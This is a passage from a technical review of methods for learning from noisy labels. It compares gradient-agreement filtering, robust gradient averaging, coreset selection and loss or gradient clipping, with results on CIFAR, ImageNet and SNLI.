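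| Wrong labels before filtering | After filtering, 100 classes | After filtering, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% | 12% |
| 40% | 31% | 32% |
| 50% | 41% | 50% |
| 60% | 53% | 68% |
| 75% | 71% | 88% |
| 90% | 89% | 97% |

The filter never makes results worse with 100 classes, but it hardly improves them once the noise rate reaches 75%. With two classes, it makes results worse when the noise rate exceeds 50%.

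Even with a perfect comparison gradient, the rule would still work poorly for 100 classes. At 75% noise, 59% of the labels it kept would be wrong, because half of the wrong examples would have a positive cosine with that gradient. But a perfect comparison gradient would allow a stricter threshold, and setting it halfway between the typical cosines of clean and wrong examples would reduce the share of wrong labels to about 12%. The gradient of all 50,000 CIFAR-100 images would be fairly close to perfect (a cosine of about 0.87 with the clean direction), but computing it would take a full pass through the data for every update.

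These figures are rough. They assume that the gradients of all clean images share one direction, but the gradients of two truck images have more in common than those of a truck and a cat. AGRA's linear classifier also has far fewer parameters than the networks behind the assumed cosines, so its gradients probably agree with each other much more closely.

Late in training, the comparison gradient can reverse even when most labels are right. The expected gradient for an image is zero when the network gives the true class a probability of 1−η. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the network gives most trucks a probability of 0.99 for "truck". An update based on a comparison batch of similar images would lower the "truck" score. A correctly labelled truck would raise the score slightly, so its gradient has a negative cosine with the comparison gradient and AGRA drops it. A truck labelled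 "ship" would lower the "truck" score, so AGRA keeps it.

This may be why AGRA did well on the YouTube comments despite so many mistaken decisions. Dropping a clean example that the classifier already fits barely affects training, since its gradient is tiny. Keeping a mislabelled example mainly reduces the classifier's overconfidence, at least in a model too small to memorise it. A large network could continue memorising the wrong label.

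### Weighting examples by similarity

Jason Wei (2020), in *Label Noise Reduction Without Assumptions*, an undergraduate thesis, compares the examples within a single batch. (The CIFAR-10N labels come from a different Wei.) Each example i gets the weight

wᵢ = Σ exp(a × cos(gᵢ, gⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the other examples j in the batch and a is a constant. The method divides the weights by their total, so that they add up to one, and updates the network with the weighted average gradient.

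Wei improved the ranking of clean above wrong examples by using only the gradient of the last layer, setting a to 4, and counting only the four highest cosines for each example. Counting only four makes sense because an image labelled "truck" mainly resembles other images with that label. A batch of 128 from ten classes contains about 13 images labelled "truck". At 40% noise, around eight of these are real trucks and the other five come from the other nine classes, so a real truck easily finds four similar gradients. At 80% noise, there are fewer than three real trucks, so the four nearest gradients must include some from wrong examples.

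The weighting is fairly mild. If the four highest cosines are 0.9 for a clean example and 0.5 for a mislabeled one, the clean example counts about five times as much. Even the least similar gradients are only down-weighted and stay in the update.

Wei trained a small five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniformly random wrong labels, five times for each method:

| Training | Accuracy over the last five epochs |
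|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% |
| Similarity weighting | 57.1% |
| Oracle that drops every wrong label | 62.3% |

The weighting gained 1.4 of a possible 6.7 points, or about a fifth. The method lost the remaining 5.2 points by failing to separate clean from wrong examples, partly because of errors in the ranking and partly because it only reduces weights. A shortage of clean data does not explain the loss, since the oracle used the same network and images. The ranking is still informative, because dropping the lowest-ranked 20% of each batch beat plain training, and dropping the highest-ranked 40% did considerably worse.

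Similarity weighting also outperformed plain training at 20, 60 and 80% noise, though Wei gives those results only in a plot. In preliminary runs on clean data, it gained about a point on CIFAR-100 and lost about a point on CIFAR-10.

### Robust averages, one parameter at a time

A mislabelled example may disturb some parameters and not others, so Chatterjee treated each parameter separately in his tests of the coherent gradients hypothesis. His winsorised gradient method sorts the values that the examples in a batch give for one parameter, replaces the c lowest with the next lowest value and the c highest with the next highest, and adds up the results. Median-of-three averaging, a later version that needs less computation, divides the batch into three groups, averages the gradients in each group, and uses the median of the three averages for each parameter.

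Take nine examples and a single parameter:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.1, 5.7 |
| Group average | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The plain average is 0.77, and most of it comes from one example. Winsorising with c = 1 replaces 5.7 with 0.4 and −0.1 with 0.0, which lowers the average to 0.19. The median of the three group averages is 0.2. If the other eight examples had a gradient of zero here, both methods would give zero, so one example could not cause a change on its own.

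Chatterjee trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST in batches of 100, with c between 0 and 8. He plots training and test accuracy and reports that with c at 2 or more, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels in the data. That share was 55% at a stated noise rate of 50%.

We would expect this if the network learned the digits and did not memorise the errors. Clipping two values at each end can do this even when dozens of the labels in a batch are wrong, probably because different examples have the extreme values for different parameters. The method can therefore affect far more than four examples in each step.

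The gap between training and test accuracy also grew more slowly as c rose. With heavy clipping, however, both accuracies peaked and then fell. Chatterjee points out that a winsorised step is no longer guaranteed to reduce the loss.

Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee (2020), in *Weak and Strong Gradient Directions*, moved the test to ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 with random labels on 0, 50 or 100% of the images. Their main method, RM3, takes the median of the current batch gradient and the two before it. At 50% noise, ordinary training fitted both clean and mislabelled examples, while RM3 fitted the clean ones well and did not learn the mislabelled ones. Averaging the same three gradients instead brought the memorisation back, so the benefit came from the median rather than from using older gradients.

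Reducing memorisation does not necessarily improve accuracy on new images by much. Zielinski and colleagues plot test accuracy without stating the values, but Chatterjee and Zielinski give figures for a related experiment in which they replaced half of the ImageNet training images with random pixels. The gap between training and test accuracy was 77.1 points with plain averaging and 25.9 points with median-of-three, and nearly all of that difference came from fitting less of the training set. Plain averaging had a training accuracy of 100%, so its test accuracy was about 23%. Median-of-three had a training accuracy just under 50%, so its test accuracy was at most about 24%.

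Wrong labels on real images probably do more harm than random pixels, so suppressing those labels may help more. Still, a smaller gap between training and test accuracy is weak evidence that a method classifies new images well.

### Looking for clusters of gradients

Mirzasoleiman, Cao and Leskovec, in *Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels* (2020), avoid a single reference gradient. Their method, CRUST, starts from the idea that clean examples of a class have similar gradients and form clusters, while wrong examples scatter. At the start of each epoch, it groups the images by the class the network predicts. Within each group it looks for a subset S of limited size that minimises

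Σ (distance from gᵢ to the nearest gⱼ in S),

where the sum runs over all examples i in the group. Each selected example then gets a weight equal to the number of examples nearest to it. CRUST also blends each selected image, and its label, with one other from the same cluster.

In most of the experiments, the subset was half the training set. With a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, CRUST reached 91.1, 86.3 and 58.3% accuracy at 20, 50 and 80% symmetric noise, while the strongest competitor reached 89.7, 84.8 and 52.3%. On CIFAR-100, CRUST reached 65.2% at 20% noise and 56.4% at 50%, the highest noise rate tested on that dataset.

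CRUST's advantage was largest at 80% noise, which Mirzasoleiman and colleagues attribute to its finding the clean examples. That can be only part of the explanation, because when 80% of the labels are wrong, a subset containing half of the data must have at least 60% wrong labels, even if it includes every clean example. Their theorem does not cover this case. It guarantees that the network will not overfit the noise if the share of wrong labels in the subset is below δ/8, where δ is the distance between neighbouring classes on a scale from −1 to 1. For ten evenly spaced classes, the limit is just under 3%.

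In the experiments at 50% noise, the subsets contained mostly right labels, and the share of right labels grew as training went on. This is also puzzling for subsets this large, because the selection rule should favour isolated examples. Leaving out an isolated wrong example adds a large distance to the sum, while leaving out one of many similar clean examples adds almost nothing. The weights probably also limit the influence of any isolated wrong examples that are selected, since each represents only itself.

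The size of the subset is a trade-off between the quality and quantity of labels. At 50% noise, a subset of 30% had the cleanest labels but was too small to train on well. In a subset of 70%, at least two in every seven labels were necessarily wrong, and the network eventually overfitted them.

### Agreement between two networks

*Gradient Agreement Hinders the Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Yan, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compares the gradients of two copies of a network. The copies start with the same weights and see the same batches for 80 epochs, then receive different images with the same mix of labels. For each block of weights, the method computes the cosine between the two copies' gradients and updates the block only if the cosine is at least 0.4. A third network then learns from the averaged predictions of the first two.

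On CIFAR-10, they measured how much each part contributes:

| Training | 20% stated noise | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks, plain cross-entropy | 88.9% | 83.6% | 63.9% |
| Two networks, random choice of updates | 83.4% | 74.3% | 57.1% |
| Two networks, agreement rule | 93.5% | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Agreement rule and third network | 93.7% | 90.5% | 78.9% |

The actual noise rates are probably 18, 45 and 72%, since the baseline scores match those Li and colleagues published for redrawn labels. The agreement rule gained 4.6, 6.2 and 13.8 points over two ordinary networks, so its benefit kept growing even when more than half the labels were wrong. The scores appear to come from each method's best epoch, so early stopping would not explain the gain.

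It is less certain that comparing gradients explains it. As published, the formula takes the cosine between the two copies' weights after a provisional step, not between the steps. This would fit the remark by Yan and colleagues that a threshold of zero lets every update through. Cosines between gradients are often negative, so a rule that compared gradients would block some updates at that threshold. On this reading, the rule stops updating a block once the two copies' weights have drifted too far apart.

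At 50% stated noise, the full method scored 90.3% when the two batches had the same mix of labels and 81.9% when they were drawn independently. Differences in which classes are present can evidently hide the disagreement caused by wrong labels, and the same probably applies to AGRA's comparison batch.

On CIFAR-100, the full method reached 61.3% accuracy at 50% stated noise and 40.8% at 80%. The result at 80% is much better than the 13% that gradient agreement filtering reached at 75% noise, but about 20 points below DivideMix at a similar noise rate.

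### Rare classes

A random comparison batch contains few examples of a rare class, so the gradients of correct examples of that class may agree poorly with the batch's gradient. To counter this, AGRA draws examples with a probability inversely proportional to the frequency of their given label. On the SMS dataset, this raised F1 from 79.0 to 87.7.

Class-weighted sampling depends on most of the rare labels being right, which is unlikely under symmetric noise. Suppose a class makes up 1% of a ten-class dataset in which 20% of labels are wrong. Correctly labeled examples of that class are then 0.8% of the data, while examples of other classes mislabeled as this one are 2.2%. Nearly three quarters of the images with the rare label are mislabeled, and class-weighted sampling would give them more influence over the comparison gradient.

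Robust averages can remove a class's signal even when all classes are equally common. For example, one parameter shifts the score for "truck" up or down for all images. In an untrained network with 100 classes, an image labelled "truck" gives this parameter a gradient of −0.99, and every other image gives it +0.01. A batch of 100 contains one image labelled "truck" on average. Winsorising with c = 2 replaces that image's −0.99 with +0.01, which removes the only gradient that would have raised the "truck" score. The signal remains only if at least three images in the batch carry the label, which happens in about 8% of batches. MNIST has ten classes, so a batch contains about ten images of each, and Chatterjee's experiment would not have revealed the problem.

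Median-of-three faced the same difficulty on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and groups of 256 images, and still learned almost the whole clean training set. But the images it failed to learn were mainly unusual ones. Zielinski and colleagues sorted the ImageNet training images by how often eight separately trained networks failed to learn them early. When they trained with RM3 on the original labels, the network fitted 99% of the easiest images and 61% of the hardest. About four fifths of the images it failed to learn came from the hardest third. Some of those surely have wrong labels in ImageNet itself, but many must be correctly labelled images that look unlike the rest.

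### The cost of single gradients, and later work

Ordinary training uses only the sum of the examples' gradients, so it never stores each one separately. Storing them all for a batch of 128 takes about 5.6 gigabytes with a ResNet18, which has 11 million parameters. When Zielinski and colleagues winsorised gradients in a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, they had to reduce the batch size to 32. Many networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each image's features using the other images in the batch, so the gradient of a single example is not well defined.

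The methods that take less compute avoid calculating a full gradient for each example. Median-of-three needs only group averages and made training about 30% slower, while RM3 reuses old gradients and added less than 1% to training time. Both lose their effect as the groups grow, because mislabeled examples average out within each group and the median differs little from the mean. CRUST uses the gradient at the input to the last layer, which can be computed directly from the network's predictions. The two-network method took 5.1 hours on CIFAR-10, against 2.1 hours for ordinary training.

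Recent work seems to use gradient comparisons more for finding unusual data than for changing each training step. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) cites several such methods for detecting anomalous inputs, including one from 2025 that looks for outlying gradients. In 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues likewise used the gradients of an already trained network to search for wrong labels. Checking after training takes less computation because the check does not have to run at every step. *Generalization vs. Memorization* still describes the median-based methods of Zielinski and colleagues as the first large-scale confirmation of the coherent gradients hypothesis, and stresses how much they narrow the gap between training and test accuracy.

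## Clipping gradients and bounding the loss

Methods that compare gradients need extra computation and a comparison gradient that points in the right direction. Clipping gradients or bounding the loss takes less computation and limits each example's influence on the update without comparing it with others. The network usually fits mislabelled examples worst, so the limit reduces their influence most, but they are down-weighted rather than removed. On image benchmarks, this approach gives large gains at 50 and 60% symmetric noise. At 80%, most of the gain disappears on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100.

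### How hard a badly fitted label pulls

Let p be the probability that the network gives to an example's label, whether that label is right or wrong. The losses in this family depend only on p, and their slopes show how strongly each one reacts to a bad fit:

- Cross-entropy is −log p. Its slope is −1/p, which has no limit as p approaches zero.
- Mean absolute error adds up the differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones (one for the given label, zero for the rest). The sum is 2(1−p). Researchers often halve it to 1−p, which has a constant slope of −1.
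- Generalised cross-entropy is (1−p^q)/q, where q is a setting between 0 and 1. Its slope is −p^(q−1). As Kurucu and colleagues explain, it turns into cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and behaves like mean absolute error at q = 1.

Training changes p only through the class scores. Raising the given label's score by a small amount raises p by p(1−p) times that amount, so the pull on the score is the size of the slope times p(1−p). The table uses q = 0.7.

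| Loss | Slope at p = 0.9 | Slope at p = 0.01 | Pull on score at p = 0.9 | Pull on score at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 1.03 | 3.98 | 0.093 | 0.039 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |

Under cross-entropy, a truck labelled "ship" with p = 0.01 produces a gradient on the labelled class's score about ten times as large as a correctly labelled truck with p = 0.9 does. Under mean absolute error, the mislabelled truck's gradient is about a ninth as large as the correctly labelled truck's. For every class score, generalised cross-entropy multiplies an example's cross-entropy gradient by p^q, and mean absolute error multiplies it by p.

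### The cost to hard clean examples

The multiplier is the same whether p is low because the label is wrong or because the image is unusual. A correctly labelled truck photographed from an odd angle may also have p = 0.01, and mean absolute error then shrinks its gradient a hundredfold, as it does for the truck labelled "ship". The network learns such images slowly or not at all.

Every example is hard at the start of training, because an untrained network with 100 classes gives each label a probability of about 0.01. Mean absolute error therefore begins with gradients a hundred times smaller than those of cross-entropy, compared with ten times smaller when there are ten classes. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, trained a ResNet-50 on clean labels with a linear loss, which is mean absolute error up to constants. It reached 94.1% on CIFAR-10,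 close to the 95.8% of cross-entropy, but only 13.7% on CIFAR-100, where cross-entropy reached 75.4%. The symmetric-loss theorem guarantees that this loss has the right minimum under symmetric noise, but on CIFAR-100 the network did not get near that minimum even with clean labels.

### Clipping the gradient of the parameters

Gradient clipping was already common for a different purpose, stopping occasional huge gradients from derailing training. The usual version shortens a batch's average gradient to a threshold length if it is longer, without changing its direction. This scales every example's contribution equally, so it can reduce the influence of a whole batch but not the relative influence of the mislabeled examples within it.

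Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) showed in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that clipping can fail for a two-class linear classifier, even with batches of one example. Clipping the classifier's gradients amounts to training with a changed loss, which matches the original for well-fitted examples and is linear for badly fitted ones. The gradient from an example on the wrong side of the boundary is then limited in size, but it never fades, however strongly the rest of the data contradicts the label.

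To show that this is not enough, they used a small dataset from earlier theoretical work. The positive examples lie near three points, (1, 0), (1/24, 5/24) and (1/24, −1/24), and the negative examples lie near the mirror images of those points. Predicting "positive" whenever the first coordinate is above zero classifies every example correctly. Half of the examples lie near (1/24, −1/24) or its mirror image.

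When 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) on any single group is lowest when the classifier's score equals log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4. The group at (1, 0) therefore keeps the weight on the first coordinate near 1.4. The group at (1/24, 5/24) needs much larger weights to reach the same score, and this mostly raises the weight on the second coordinate. Once that weight exceeds the first, the classifier gets the whole group at (1/24, −1/24) wrong, and its accuracy drops to 50%. Mizrahi and colleagues confirmed this outcome at 20% noise for the logistic loss and its straight-line version. At 45%, the rate in the original paper, their results did not exactly match the published ones.

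This is a worst case, and Menon and colleagues point out that real data are usually less adversarial and real networks are not linear. Still, it shows that capping the gradient's length does not guarantee robustness to wrong labels, even on an easy task with far less noise than would prevent learning.

### Clipping with respect to the probability

Their remedy clips a different quantity. An example's gradient is the slope of the loss in p multiplied by the gradient of p itself. Menon and colleagues cap only the slope, at a threshold τ above 1. Since the slope of cross-entropy is 1/p, the cap takes effect when p falls to 1/τ, and the resulting loss is

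−log p, if p is above 1/τ,

1 + log τ − τp, if p is 1/τ or less.

The two pieces meet at p = 1/τ with the same value and the same slope. Below that point, the loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by τp, so the gradient with respect to the scores goes to zero as p does. With τ = 2, clipping starts at p = 0.5 and the loss never exceeds 1.69. With τ = 10, it starts at p = 0.1 and the maximum loss is 3.30. On the small dataset with 20% noise, Mizrahi and colleagues found that training with this loss always produced a classifier that made no errors.

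Menon and colleagues prove that under symmetric noise, the best classifier for clean data has a loss on noisy data within a constant of the minimum. The guarantee is modest, because a bounded loss can never exceed its minimum by more than its upper bound. The experiments are more informative. The table gives results from Mizrahi and colleagues, who reran the image experiments with a ResNet-50 after obtaining corrected settings from the original researchers.

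| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 60% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.8% | 44.0% | 75.4% | 26.7% |
| Cross-entropy, ordinary clipping | 89.3% | 67.6% | 23.5% | 12.9% |
| Linear loss | 94.1% | 58.6% | 13.7% | 3.9% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 95.3% | 53.3% | 73.3% | 40.3% |
| Cross-entropy clipped in p | 94.8% | 73.2% | 60.6% | 24.3% |
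| Generalised cross-entropy clipped in p | 95.4% | 54.3% | 72.7% | 42.2% |

On CIFAR-10, clipping in p scored 1 point below plain cross-entropy on clean labels, but 9 points above it at 20% noise, 20 at 40% and 29 at 60%. The advantage grew steadily, with no sharp change as noise passed 50%. Menon and colleagues chose τ = 2 for this dataset from two candidates, using validation labels with 60% noise, so the setting suited the highest noise rate in the experiment.

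Ordinary clipping unexpectedly gained 24 points on CIFAR-10 at 60% noise, where the original paper had reported a gain of about 4, and it ruined training on CIFAR-100 even with clean labels. Its threshold was a very strict 0.1, which keeps every step short. The CIFAR-10 runs had four times as many steps as the CIFAR-100 runs (twice the epochs, with half the batch size). Strict clipping probably slowed learning on both datasets, so that the CIFAR-10 network still learned the classes but had less opportunity to memorise errors, while training on CIFAR-100 ended before the network had learned enough.

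On CIFAR-100, clipping the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to p did not help at 60% noise. With τ = 10, it scored slightly below plain cross-entropy at every noise rate above 20%, and a looser threshold of 50 raised the score at 60% noise only to 26.9%. Generalised cross-entropy gained almost 14 points. A slow start can't explain the difference, because at p = 0.01 the gradient of generalised cross-entropy is less than half that of the clipped loss with τ = 10. Its gradient is larger only when p is below about 0.0005. Perhaps this lets the network recover classes to which it assigns almost no probability, which a hard cap makes difficult, but neither group of researchers tested this.

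### Clipping the class scores

Bounding a network's scores also bounds its loss. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) introduces LogitClip, which shrinks any vector of class scores that exceeds a maximum length before the softmax. This leaves the predicted class unchanged. In a simple variant that keeps every score between −1 and 1, a ten-class network gives every label a probability between 0.015 and 0.45, so cross-entropy stays between 0.80 and 4.21. A wrong label therefore cannot produce a very large loss, and the network cannot fit it completely.

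On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, LogitClip raised the accuracy of cross-entropy from 70.9% to 84.4%. It raised the accuracy of generalised cross-entropy, which already limits the gradient, only from 85.5% to 85.9%. With LogitClip, at least seven other losses ended between 84% and 87%. How a method bounds the loss seems to matter little at 50% noise, as long as the loss is bounded.

### A threshold that changes during training

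A fixed cap has to suit a network that fits nothing at the start of training and nearly everything at the end. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, keep the loss of Menon and colleagues but reset τ as training proceeds:

1. Store the cross-entropy values of the latest 4,096 training examples.
2. Every 32 steps, fit two bell curves to these values. Treat the curve with the lower average as the clean examples and the other as the wrong ones.
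3. For a candidate τ, calculate the average clipped slope under each curve, and divide the average for the wrong examples by the average for the clean ones.
4. Choose the τ that brings this ratio down to a target 1 + ε.

Suppose all clean examples have p = 0.8 and all mislabeled ones have p = 0.05. Their slopes are 1.25 and 20, a ratio of 16. A target ratio of 3 gives τ = 3.75, which clips every example with p below 0.27. A target ratio of 1.2 gives τ = 1.5, which clips every example with p below 0.67.

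The target also changes during training. Ye and colleagues found that the best ε depended on the learning rate, so they set it to 20 times the learning rate on both CIFAR datasets. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold after 50 and 100 of the 150 epochs, which makes the targets 3, 1.2 and 1.02. The loss is therefore similar to cross-entropy at first, which allows fast learning, and close to mean absolute error by the last stage, which resists noise.

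The ratio compares an average wrong example with an average clean one, regardless of how many there are of each. At 80% noise there are four wrong examples for every clean one, so a target of 3 lets the wrong examples contribute twelve times as much slope in total as the clean ones. Much of that cancels if the errors are spread evenly over the classes, but the method does not tighten the cap when wrong labels are in the majority.

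Ye and colleagues also prove that the excess in expected clean loss caused by symmetric noise is at most (log τ)/s, where s = 1 − ηK/(K−1) is the factor by which the noise shrinks the useful part of the gradient. With ten classes and τ = 2, the bound is 1.56 at 50% noise and 6.2 at 80%. The loss can't exceed 1.69 at this τ, so the bound is barely informative at 50% and uninformative at 80%. At high noise rates, it is useful only when τ is close to 1.

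### From 50% to 80% wrong labels

Ye and colleagues compared their method with eleven other losses, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. They report the average over the last ten epochs for three runs. Every run, including the baseline, also used ordinary gradient clipping at a loose threshold of 5. The table shows a selection of their results. Focal loss is cross-entropy with less weight on well-fitted examples. Taylor cross-entropy replaces the logarithm with the first few terms of a series, which also caps the slope.

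| Loss | CIFAR-10, 50% wrong | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 50% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6% | 36.0% | 49.6% | 8.9% |
| Mean absolute error | 75.8% | 18.8% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 85.4% | 34.7% | 65.2% | 12.0% |
| LogitClip | 79.3% | 35.8% | 62.6% | 13.2% |
| Fixed threshold in p | 84.6% | 34.2% | 48.9% | 15.8% |
| Taylor cross-entropy | 84.6% | 43.7% | 63.8% | 23.1% |
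| Changing threshold | 85.2% | 43.8% | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Changing threshold, focal loss | 85.4% | 41.4% | 66.7% | 31.3% |

On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, a changing clipping threshold gave almost the same accuracy as a fixed one (85.2% against 84.6%). At 80% noise, the changing threshold was nearly ten points better (43.8% against 34.2%). Taylor cross-entropy matched the changing threshold at 80% noise without adapting anything, although its scores varied by about five points between runs.

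The two-curve fit may not explain much of the gain at 80% noise either. Ye and colleagues also tried lowering τ linearly from 10 during training, which requires no estimate of which labels are wrong. This schedule reached 42.0% at 80% noise but only 81.0% at 50%. Another hand-made schedule reached 85.0% at 50% noise but only 21.3% at 80%. The fit's main benefit seems to be that a single setting worked at both noise rates.

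As noise rose from 50% to 80%, the changing threshold's lead over plain cross-entropy shrank from 34 points to 8 on CIFAR-10 but went from 18 to 20 on CIFAR-100. The number of classes may explain the difference. In a ten-class network that has learned the noisy label probabilities, a clean example has a loss of 0.69 and a mislabelled one 2.89 at 50% noise, but at 80% the losses are 1.61 and 2.42. With 100 classes, they are 1.61 and 4.82 at 80%. The smaller gap with ten classes makes wrong labels much harder to detect for any method that relies on their high loss. A bounded loss makes the network more confident than in this calculation, so the real gaps should be wider. Ye and colleagues warn that the two-curve fit may become unreliable at high noise rates.

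Higher scores are possible on CIFAR-10. CRUST, which looks for clusters of similar gradients, reached 58.3% at the same stated rate of symmetric noise. Part of the drop may come from tuning, because Ye and colleagues chose every method's settings at 50% noise and reused them at 80%. This treats the methods equally, but it tests how well their settings transfer rather than how well each method can perform when tuned for 80% noise.

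The experimental set-up also matters a great deal at 80% noise. Kurucu and colleagues' score for combined normalised and reverse cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 differs by ten points from Birrell and Ebrahimi's. Ye and colleagues report 26.4% for the same loss, almost 20 points below the lower of those two scores. The three scores are further apart than those of the best and worst losses in the CIFAR-10 column for 80% noise.

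### Losses that set their own strength

Two losses from 2025 try to remove the need for such tuning. Kurucu and colleagues add mean absolute error to a modified cross-entropy,

(−log p)^(1−μ) / Γ(2−μ),

where Γ(2−μ) is a number that depends only on μ. At μ = 0 this term is ordinary cross-entropy. At μ = 1 it is a constant, which leaves only mean absolute error. At p = 0.01, the slope of the whole loss falls from 101 at μ = 0 to about 27 at μ = 0.5 and 1 at μ = 1, so the loss softens the pull of bad fits but caps it only at the far end.

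The network learns μ along with its other parameters, and the value μ reaches depends on how well the network fits the examples. Raising μ from 0 to 1 changes the modified term from 4.6 to 1 for an example with p = 0.01, and from 0.1 to 1 for one with p = 0.9. Badly fitted examples therefore push μ up and well-fitted ones push it down, so noisier datasets should end up with a higher μ. Hard clean examples also push it up, so μ may end up too high on a difficult dataset with good labels.

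Birrell and Ebrahimi weight each example during training, choosing the weights that minimise the weighted average loss within a budget δ for how far they may depart from equal weights. In one version, an example with loss L gets a weight proportional to e^(−L/λ), where λ follows from the budget and changes during training. With cross-entropy, this gives p^(1/λ), the same multiplier as in generalised cross-entropy with q = 1/λ. For a fixed λ, the two objectives have the same minimum over the training set. The newer method adds a way to set q during training.

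Their theorem guarantees that the true labels are the unique solution if every wrong label is less likely than the right one, the noise rate is the same for all images, the data are unlimited and the budget is correct. For this version, the correct budget is −log(1−η), which is 0.69 at 50% noise and 1.61 at 80%. The guarantee therefore holds up to the identifiability limit for symmetric noise, but setting the budget requires knowing the noise rate.

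### Clipping single examples in a text experiment

In one text experiment, clipping appears to fail when exactly half the labels are wrong. In *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026) trained RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, on only 1,536 examples from SNLI. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

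They also estimated the gradients instead of calculating them, which saves memory. At each step, the procedure shifts all the parameters slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and records the difference in each example's loss. That difference gives the slope of the example's loss along that direction. The procedure clips each slope to lie between −c and c, averages the clipped slopes, and uses the average to move the parameters along the direction.

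Averaged over many random directions, clipping multiplies an example's gradient g by 2Φ(c/‖g‖) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With c = 50, a gradient of length 25 keeps 95% of its length, one of length 50 keeps 68%, and one of length 500 keeps 8%. The average clipped gradient therefore levels off at a length of about 40 and does not shrink for examples the model fits very badly. Menon and colleagues proved that a similar kind of clipping is unreliable in the worst case, but clipping could still improve results on ordinary data.

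With 30% of the labels wrong, test accuracy was 73.7% with clipping and 68.1% without it. The advantage was smaller at 10% noise (79.4% against 77.6%) and disappeared at 50%. The clipped runs used a learning rate ten times as high as the unclipped runs. Each rate was close to the best for its method on the original labels, but some of the gap under noise may come from the difference in learning rate.

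Clipping may help mainly because the gradients are estimates. On the original labels, it raised accuracy from 80.7% to 83.2% with estimated gradients, but only from 87.8% to 88.2% with calculated ones. Winsorising the slopes in each batch gave no clear gain. Gollapudi and colleagues ran the noise experiment only with estimated gradients, so it is unclear how much of the 5.6-point gain would carry over to an ordinary image classifier.

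They also checked which examples the method clips. At 10% noise, they set aside the examples with flipped labels and, from the rest, the most frequently clipped examples, which made up 15% of the training set. Training without clipping reached 77.6% accuracy on all the data, 80.4% without the flipped examples, and 81.5% without either group. Removing the hard examples therefore did not hurt accuracy here. Some of them have wrong labels in SNLI itself, though perhaps fewer than the researchers think. One pair that they list as mislabelled describes people in a restaurant and then states that the diners are at a restaurant. SNLI labels the second sentence as following from the first, which looks correct.

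Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the failure at 50% noise to the true labels becoming ambiguous, so that clean and wrong examples behave alike. This would be right if all the errors in a class went to a single other class. If the errors are split evenly between the two other classes, half the labels are still right at 50% noise and each wrong class has only a quarter, so ambiguity begins at 67%. The paper, including its appendix, describes the labels only as randomly mislabelled or flipped and does not specify how the researchers chose the new label.

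Even with evenly spread errors, clipping could stop helping well before 67%. The table assumes a network that has learned the noisy label probabilities exactly. It compares wrong and clean examples by the length of their error term p − y, the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label. The last column multiplies the 1,536 examples by s² to give the equivalent number of clean ones.

| Wrong labels | Share of the right label | Share of each wrong label | Error term, wrong relative to clean | Equivalent clean examples |
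|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 10.7 | 1,110 |
| 30% | 70% | 15% | 3.0 | 465 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 1.5 | 96 |
| 60% | 40% | 30% | 1.2 | 15 |
| 67% | 33% | 33% | 1.0 | 0 |

At 30% noise, a mislabeled example has three times the error of a clean one, so capping gradient size mostly affects mislabeled examples. At 50%, the factor is only 1.5, and ordinary differences between examples could easily hide it. Clipping then weakens clean and mislabeled examples almost equally, although a learner with enough data could still find the right labels. At this noise rate, the training set is also equivalent to fewer than 100 clean examples, so any method has little to learn from.

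The published clipping counts are not enough to determine which explanation is right. At 10 and 30% noise, the method clipped mislabeled examples far more often than correctly labeled ones. The plot in which the two groups look alike comes from a run with 70% noise, where the labels would be misleading even if the errors were spread evenly. Counts at 50 and 60% noise, with a stated rule for flipping labels, would show whether clipping stops distinguishing the two groups while the labels are still informative.

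## Selecting, relabelling and reweighting examples beyond half wrong labels

Clipping reduces the effect of a wrong label, but the network still trains towards that label. Other methods choose which labels to use, replace doubtful ones with the network's own predictions, or use a few labels known to be right to weight the examples. The strongest of these methods reach about 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 72% of labels wrong, and 60% on CIFAR-100 with almost 80% wrong. Gradient agreement filtering reached only 13% on CIFAR-100 with 75% wrong. The other methods may do better because they keep learning from an image after they stop relying on its label. Experiments at high noise partly support this explanation.

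### Small-loss selection and co-teaching

Small-loss selection relies on networks learning right labels before wrong ones. While the wrong labels still have high losses, a network that trains only on the lowest-loss examples should avoid most of them. But a network that selects its own examples can reinforce its mistakes. If it gives a truck labelled "ship" a low loss, it trains on that label, which lowers the loss further and makes the network select the image again.

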